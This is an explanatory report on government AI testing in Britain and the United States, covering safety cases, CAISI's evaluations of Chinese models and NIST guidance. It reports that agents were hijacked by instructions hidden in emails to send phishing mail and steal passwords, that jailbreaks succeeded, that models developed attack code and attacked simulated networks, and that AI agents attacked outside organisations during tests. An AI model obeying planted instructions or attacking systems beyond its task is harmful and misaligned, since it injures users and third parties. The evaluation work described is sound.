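Later review is much less useful for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. In October 2026 the institute tested one safeguard for open-weight protein models, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but the institute warned that it might not last if users trained the model further. A safety case for an open-weight model would have to cover changes users might make to the model as well as their prompts.

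### Who checks the developer's argument

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the risks, the threshold and the tests, and it also profits from the release. It could leave out an awkward risk model or set a threshold it already knows it can meet. The finished document might look rigorous but do little more than justify a decision the company had already made.

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified related gaps in British policy, including a lack of agreed definitions of harms and acceptable risks, of independent verification of safety claims, and of safety evidence before release. While these gaps remain, a developer can decide both how much risk is acceptable and whether its own model stays within that limit.

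The main reply is that developers already make these arguments without writing them down. *Safety case template for frontier AI* points out that risk models, proxy tasks and capability tests all rely on implicit arguments about safety. A company that reports "0 of 20" and then releases its model has assumed that the test resembled a real attack and that 20 runs were enough. A safety case records those assumptions. In the water company example, an outside expert could object that skilled groups are the likelier attackers and identify exactly which part of the argument fails as a result, which would be much harder to do from the score alone.

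This is a good reason to prefer a written case to an unexplained score, but it answers the objection only if somebody independent reads the case and can act on it. In Britain's nuclear industry, operators submit safety cases to a regulator that can refuse permission for the work. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to challenge a developer's case, but no power to refuse permission. Reviewers may also focus on the risks the case describes and miss those the developer left out, so it would help if they listed the main risks themselves before reading it.

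The question is becoming more practical because companies have started to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes.

### From a menu of practices towards standards

A safety case needs a threshold, and the British government had been asking companies to set thresholds since before the institute existed. On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, it published a list of safety practices for frontier developers. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers nine processes:

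- scaling up capabilities responsibly
- evaluating and red-teaming models
- reporting on models and sharing information
- securing models against theft
- taking in reports of vulnerabilities
- identifying AI-generated material
- researching AI risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling and auditing training data

Leading companies had already committed to six of these in July 2023. The government called the list a "potential menu" and did not require any combination.

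The process closest to a safety case is responsible capability scaling. A developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which extra protections it will add at each threshold. It also prepares to pause if those protections are not ready. The thresholds should be based on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed one. The government suggested lower "buffer" thresholds so that developers would act before reaching the most worrying level. It recognised that tests were unlikely to detect every risk reliably and advised developers to also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

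When a model crossed a threshold, the developer would tell the relevant government authorities and explain how it planned to respond. It would contact them again before release, after putting the protections in place and assessing the remaining risk. A safety case could document that second step, since it links the tests and safeguards to the release decision. In February 2025 the institute similarly presented safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks.

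Three years after the menu appeared, the government had begun to talk about common standards. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". He wanted them to secure transparency and access and make AI development safe, and he promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. If AI standards followed that pattern, countries could agree on what developers should document but differ on whether to require it.

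The next day the Foreign Secretary told the UN Security Council that governments needed "a system of assurance around model development" to establish trust that models were safe, and warned that companies "cannot simply be left to their own devices" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute set out its part in this work on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warned that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. In its view, the most urgent need was for new technical practices and controls to catch up with risks that now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The 2023 menu had already recommended risk assessments before training, partly because somebody might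 steal or leak a dangerous model. By October 2026, AI agents had attacked outside organisations during tests, which was a more direct reason to assess risks early. A safety argument that a developer completes just before release would come too late for such risks.

To develop technical standards, the institute would first work with developers and others to establish best practice, drawing on its three years of testing and on partners such as the US centre. That practice could later inform formal standards. The institute stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", which fits its lack of legal powers. This approach may make companies more willing to share what they have learned, but developers could ignore the resulting practices.

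On the day the institute published its paper, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious incidents could be properly reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details were still undecided. Incident reports could reveal errors in a developer's safety case, but reporting rules alone would not require the developer to write one before release.

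## The United States: testing agreements, lost staff and a dispute over British access

The US centre has a far smaller budget than the AI Security Institute, but most of the leading AI companies are American, so it can negotiate with them at home. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Since 2023 it has had three names and lost several directors. During 2026 the White House took more control over what the centre published and, for a time, over whether British testers could get access to new American models.

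### Three names in three years

The Department of Commerce created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure by national security standards. It also became the government's main contact for companies that wanted testing or joint research.

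America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy programme, gave the centre a new task that shaped most of its later publications. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, the plan required the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The centre also had to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether foreign systems have security flaws or spread "malign foreign influence". As a result, its reports cover national rivalry as well as danger, unlike most British test reports.

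The third name came about because President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports, and federal agencies began to write SI instead of AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI topic page with a new title, though it still lists an "AI Risk Management Framework". The National Science Foundation now calls itself a major funder of "SI research" on its page *Super Intelligence*. The new usage can mislead because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while the agencies now apply it to all AI.

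The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. News reports from October still describe it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, so this renaming seems to have changed its work much less than the 2025 renaming did.

### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in 2024. That year, the centre and the British institute jointly tested one model from each company. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

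Under these agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, similar to the "helpful only" models that the British institute requests. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret knowledge of weapons without exposing it.

NIST's own staff specialise in measurement, so the centre relies on other agencies for much of this knowledge, through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce had grown by May 2026. Its members can take part in evaluations and regularly give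 feedback on them.

In May the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models then unreleased. Outsiders cannot check this figure, because the announcement does not define an evaluation and the centre has published reports on only a few named models. A model tested for both cyber and biological risks might count once or twice. In the announcement, the centre also referred to "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no power to delay a release. The American agreements resemble the British ones in that respect.

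Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that its link first led to an error message and later redirected to the centre's site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain why. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security. Neither article about the removal says that the agreements themselves ended.

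### Five reports on Chinese models

The centre's published evaluations of Chinese models show its methods much more clearly than the agreements do. All the models it evaluated are open-weight, though it published the last report a few days before the weights were due for release.

| Report | Model tested | Comparison models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks |
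| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
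| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and unnamed US models | Well behind the best US models at cyber-attacks |

The 2025 DeepSeek study was the broadest, covering performance, cost, security, political content and popularity. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the centre had built with universities and other agencies.

One security test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

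The political test measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI added more questions and tested in four languages. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English or reporting a single average would not have shown this difference.

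In the December report, too, the scores deserve more attention than the summary. The report called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, but between the two models the score on CVE-Bench, one of two cyber benchmarks, rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, a large gain. Both models scored 40% on the other, Cybench. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi K2 Thinking had the best score of all seven models, including GPT-5.

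### How to measure a lag in months

For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the centre combined many test scores into a single estimate of ability. It based the method on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty (CAISI, 2026). The centre treated the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

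pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. The centre then converts ability to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. Opus 4.6, which scored 999, would have about a 76% chance. To express a gap in months, the centre looks for the date when American models were at the Chinese model's current level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

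DeepSeek's own figures suggested a much smaller gap. They put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In the centre's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and roughly matched it in science. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on three others:

- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where it scored 46% against 63%
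- PortBench, in which models translate software from one programming language to another, where it scored 44% against 60%
- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 hard hacking challenges, where it scored 32% against 46%

The centre kept the PortBench tasks secret, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used. Secrecy reduces the risk that a model was trained on the test questions, which would inflate its scores. However, the hacking challenges come from a public website, so training on test questions probably does not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be better at answering exam questions than at long practical tasks.

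The centre chose its full set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against picking tests that make a rival look bad. It gave cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equal weight, though another evaluator could reasonably give mathematics more. The hacking score was an estimate based on part of the 285 challenges. The "eight months" figure is therefore a useful summary of one set of tests, but a different mix would give a different number.

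The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models covers only cyber skills. It is based on the institute's own tasks, which consist of narrow tests at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. The two bodies broadly agree on GLM-5.2, since the American centre put its cyber skills level with those of a model about four months older.

### GLM-5.2 and the problem of unequal safeguards

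The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The assessment describes the tests in enough detail for readers to see how the set-up affects the comparison.

The evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers they controlled. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had configured the model correctly. For the mathematics tests, they used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. This careful treatment of a rival's product makes the low scores elsewhere more believable.

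The centre switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, when measuring capability, and switched them on when measuring safety. It tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters in both cases because people who download the model get none. The safety comparison is therefore between an American service with all its protections and a Chinese model without extra filters. That is fair for a company choosing between them, but it is weaker evidence of how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

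In the centre's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when an agent task required it to develop attack code step by step. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although the American models held out longer against attacks tailored to each model. The centre pointed out that users can remove the trained refusals from any open-weight model, so its figures show the least harmful help a determined person could get from the model.

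### Kimi K3, tested with the British

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI jointly published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and the assessment relied mainly on two of those.

Carnegie Mellon University built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 real security flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. A model gets a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The hardest stage is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the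 best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the British institute had used for Mythos Preview. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times. If Kimi K3 and the best model had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 2% of comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). Ten runs each were therefore enough to show a difference between these two models, although they had been too few to show one between two versions of Mythos Preview.

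Even one success matters because anyone will be able to download the model. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms.

Several choices make the gap hard to interpret. As Shen pointed out, the American comparison models are unnamed, so nobody can repeat the comparison or see how old the models were. The American models also ran without the outer safeguards that their public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses.

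GLM-5.2's score also changed between the two July reports, from 21.4% to 24% on the same benchmark. The joint assessment gives no reason. The difference does not alter the conclusion, but even one institute's scores depend on how it runs each test.

### Criticism of the centre's choices

The main complaint has been about political framing. Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself was more careful. MeriTalk quotes its statements that the results were preliminary, that the measurements had known "methodological limitations" and that it did not endorse any model.

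*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by the software developer Eric Hartford, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, hidden access or data theft in DeepSeek's models. Hartford presented his view of the centre's motives as personal opinion. His factual point matters because "security risk" can suggest spying, while the tests measured how easily an outsider could manipulate the models. The political test looks only for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, so it cannot show whether a model repeats the claims of any other government.

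The centre's findings on cost are harder for the critics to explain. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it published that result too. It could have left the comparison out if it only wanted to flatter American companies. The measurements look sounder than the slogans that accompanied the first report, but the government's choice of subject still matters, because the centre published far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about the American models it tested privately.

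A former State Department official made the opposite complaint in Just Security, calling American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official, who led the department's AI diplomacy, saw the centre test DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government. The official also wrote that the British institute, the most capable body of its kind, had never published a separate assessment of a Chinese model before Kimi K3.

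### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

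A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. The sources identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that excessive testing by anyone could slow releases. The White House spokeswoman did not address the reported halt directly and said the whole administration was working closely together.

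Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The halt was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both came out afterwards. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so the centre must have finished it no earlier than 17 July. Both reports concern Chinese models. If officials kept allowing such reports while withholding results on American models, the public would learn mainly about the flaws of foreign AI, even if each report was accurate. There is no public explanation of why these two reports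 appeared.

The new testing process is also hard to examine. In early November the administration refused to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, key documents about its voluntary testing framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides had reached an agreement in September after a freedom of information lawsuit.

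### Lost directors and a move towards the White House

The centre also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the White House intervened four days after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials asked him to resign, while the Associated Press later wrote that he was fired. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which had been in conflict with the administration since refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. SC Media reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run the centre temporarily.

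That month, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that American vetting of AI models had "little influence over real outcomes", even though the United States produces the best models. The British institute, by contrast, is its government's main office for this work.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of its leaders comes from NIST. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

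Eight days later The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Reuters summary carried by CNA added that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

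Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy over consumer protection and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

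Both could turn out to be right, because a unit can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish. So far there is better evidence for the loss of freedom than for the gain in influence. Publication stopped, one director apparently lost his post because of his former employer, and the budget was still $10 million in November. However, nobody has shown that officials changed a test result. The British institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office and continues to publish, so closeness to political leaders does not necessarily stop a unit from publishing. It matters more whether outsiders can see enough of the results to notice interference.

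### The dispute over British access

Because the American centre published so little, the British institute became a more important public source of government test results on American models. In September its access to those models came into doubt.

In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, Straight Arrow News reported. In September Anthropic announced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but made it available only to a group of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged in a letter that it did not have the model.

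On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official defended the policy to Politico "because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. On 25 September a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

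Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed the request. Each declined to comment to one of the news organisations, and neither had replied to Kelly (2026) when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* appeared.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in the Straits Times, reported no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

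The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 in September | Anthropic's announcement and the institute's letter, both public |
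| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Press reports based on unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears to have agreed"; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph's report, without public confirmation from Washington or the companies |
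| The institute had access to the newest models by 12 October | Narayan's public statement, which named only Gemini 4 Argon |

Narayan's statement fits the reported reversal but does not prove it. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but he named a Google model. When asked about access, he also spoke of the future, saying he was confident that the institute "will be able to test" the latest models. If the Americans tested first, this would not necessarily harm British testing, provided their testing was short and the institute still had time before release. The dispute showed that a voluntary agreement between a company and the institute can fail because of a third party, even when both want it to continue. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

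## The United States: guidance on how to run and report a test

The American centre also writes guidance for other testers, and it continued to do so as its assessments of models became rarer. On 24 November 2026, about two weeks after the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, the centre released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers human uplift evaluations, which measure how much a model helps its users.

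### From draft to reference text

NIST usually publishes a draft, invites comments for a month or two, revises the text and issues a final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gave readers 60 days to comment on the draft of NIST AI 800-2, the main text on running and reporting tests. Some documents go through a second draft, and some never become final.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
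|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk of misuse | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | First draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for test results | Published, February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published, 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | First draft, November 2026 |

The last number belongs to a new series, and NIST moved its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems there too in November, changing its number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) lists Xander Davies of the British institute as an author, so experts from the two countries were still writing guidance together after the dispute over access to models.

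These documents are voluntary, but buyers and courts often need a description of good practice, and NIST's are free, detailed and open to industry comment before they become final. Buyers can require compliance in a contract. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires many contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171 when they handle sensitive information. In a negligence case, lawyers can use federal guidance as evidence of what reasonable care involves. A 2018 Ohio law also gives companies a defence against some claims after a data breach if their security reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

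The AI testing guidance is too new to have a comparable history. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) nevertheless advises financial institutions to engage with NIST's work on AI agents before it influences procurement requirements and supervision. A contract that cites NIST guidance also depends on a text that politicians can change. Slides from NIST (2026) show that the AI Action Plan called for the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

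### The benchmark guidance, stage by stage

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. The centre wrote it for technical staff at companies that develop, test or deploy AI. The January draft appears to be the latest version, but NAAIMES (2026), the international network's guidance, already refers readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices in detail.

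Evaluators first define what they want to find out, then choose a benchmark that can measure it. Average performance may be enough for a company choosing an office assistant. For a high-stakes risk assessment, the draft suggests looking at a model's best or worst behaviour, because one dangerous success can matter more than the average.

Next, evaluators design and run the test. The draft gives four design principles: comparability between models, relevance to real use, control of costs, and getting good performance out of the model. These can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simpler but may hold back a model that the prompt doesn't suit, a problem the centre had to deal with when it tested GLM-5.2. Evaluators should also document their settings, track results over time and look for bugs in the test.

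In the final stage, evaluators estimate the uncertainty, share the details and limit their claims to what the test can support. The draft recommends considering results for individual questions as well as totals. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

A report in this spirit, with some details added that earlier tests have shown to matter, would record:

- what the evaluators wanted to find out, and why they chose this benchmark
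- the exact model version, the test date and which safeguards were on
- the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts per question
- the scoring rules, including what happens to refusals and unfinished answers
- any checks for faulty questions, software bugs and answers in the training data
- a comparison, such as the score of human experts
- the margin of error and which sources of uncertainty it includes
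- results for each question, with transcripts where release is safe
- what the result does not establish

### What 72% on 200 questions could mean

Suppose a company announces only that its new model scored 72% on 200 chemistry questions, or 144 correct answers. Each row of the table adds one invented detail.

| Missing detail | What the full report might show | How the result changes |
|---|---|---|
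| Question format | Each question had four options | Guessing alone would score about 25% |
| Attempts | The model had five tries per question, and one success was enough | Its average success rate per try could be as low as 22% |
| Refusals | The model refused 30 questions | It got 144 of the other 170 right, or 85% |
| Answer key | Errors in the key cost the model 16 correct answers | The true score was 160 of 200, or 80% |
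| Training data | The model had seen 80 questions in training and got 76 right | It got 68 of the 120 new questions right, or 57% |
| Human baseline | Experts averaged 90% | The model is well below expert level |

The refusals show why the purpose of the test has to be decided first. A company choosing a chatbot for students may care about the 72%, since its users will encounter the refusals. Someone assessing what the model could do for an attacker should give more weight to the 85%, because an attacker may get past the safeguards. Even that figure doesn't measure whether the model could have answered the 30 questions it refused.

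A complete report would still leave some uncertainty due to chance. With one attempt per question, the 95% interval for 144 correct answers out of 200 is about 65–78%. The draft distinguishes two sources of this variation: the model may answer the same question differently next time, and another set of questions might be easier or harder. For *n* questions with *k* attempts each, the variance of the average score is

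(B + W/k) / n

B measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures the average variation between attempts at the same question. Suppose the model always solves 120 of the questions, never solves 32, and solves the other 48 half the time. That gives an expected score of 72%, with B = 0.1416 and W = 0.06.

| What the company claims | Margin with one attempt each | Margin with five attempts each |
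|---|---|---|
| The model's ability on these 200 questions | ±3.4 points | ±1.5 points |
| The model's ability on similar questions generally | ±6.2 points | ±5.4 points |

More attempts at each question help a lot with the narrow claim, for which B drops out of the formula, but much less with the broad one. If the company treated five attempts at each question as 1,000 independent answers, it would report a margin of ±2.8 points for the broad claim, about half the correct one. AI 800-3 addresses this problem with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate each question's difficulty along with the AI model's performance. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

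The Princeton researchers argued that an average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. One model might solve the same 144 of the 200 questions every time, while another has a 72% chance of solving any given question. Both would average 72%, but over five attempts the second would answer only about 39 questions correctly all five times. A company could keep the first model away from tasks it is known to fail, but could not predict the second model's failures.

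The researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They called these findings preliminary. In their comment, they asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### The unfinished guidance on misuse

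AI 800-1 is for developers and covers much more than testing. According to JD Supra's *AI Testing*, the July 2024 draft had seven objectives, each with recommended practices. The objectives are for developers to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model against theft, measure the risk of misuse, address that risk before release, respond to misuse after release, and be open about what they have done.

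The centre issued a second draft in January 2025, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments until 15 March. The administration changed during that period, and no final version seems to have appeared. AI 800-2 cites the draft a year later, so the centre did not reject it.

NIST may have dropped AI 800-1, though the new numbering is only weak evidence of this. If AI 100-2 became SP 2400-102, AI 800-1 should become SP 2400-801, but the uplift draft now has that number. Guidance on uplift would mainly serve the objective of measuring risk, so developers would still lack a final text in this series on when the remaining risk is low enough for release.

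### Zero drafts for formal standards

NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards. In March 2025 it announced its "zero drafts" project to give standards committees a nearly complete text to start from. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and submits it through the usual procedure. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists four original topics, of which NIST took up two: testing, and documentation of models and datasets.

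*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft released in July 2026, proposes seven fields for documenting a dataset and eight for documenting a model.

| Field | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | – |
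| Design | – | Optional |
| Training | – | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer could meet the basic template's requirements without reporting any tests. If it did report one, it would have to put the result under "Evaluation", but "72% on 200 questions" might be enough. NIST kept the template loose so that it would suit every kind of model. Anyone can write a stricter "profile" for a particular use. A profile can make optional fields compulsory but cannot relax the basic requirements. A medical profile, for example, could require a privacy policy. The draft includes a more detailed default profile, so what a developer has to report will depend largely on which profile a buyer or regulator chooses.

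The template also covers only a model's architecture and parameters. It leaves out the filters that check answers before a user sees them, because NIST considers documentation of whole AI systems less mature. A company could therefore complete the template without describing one of its product's main safeguards.

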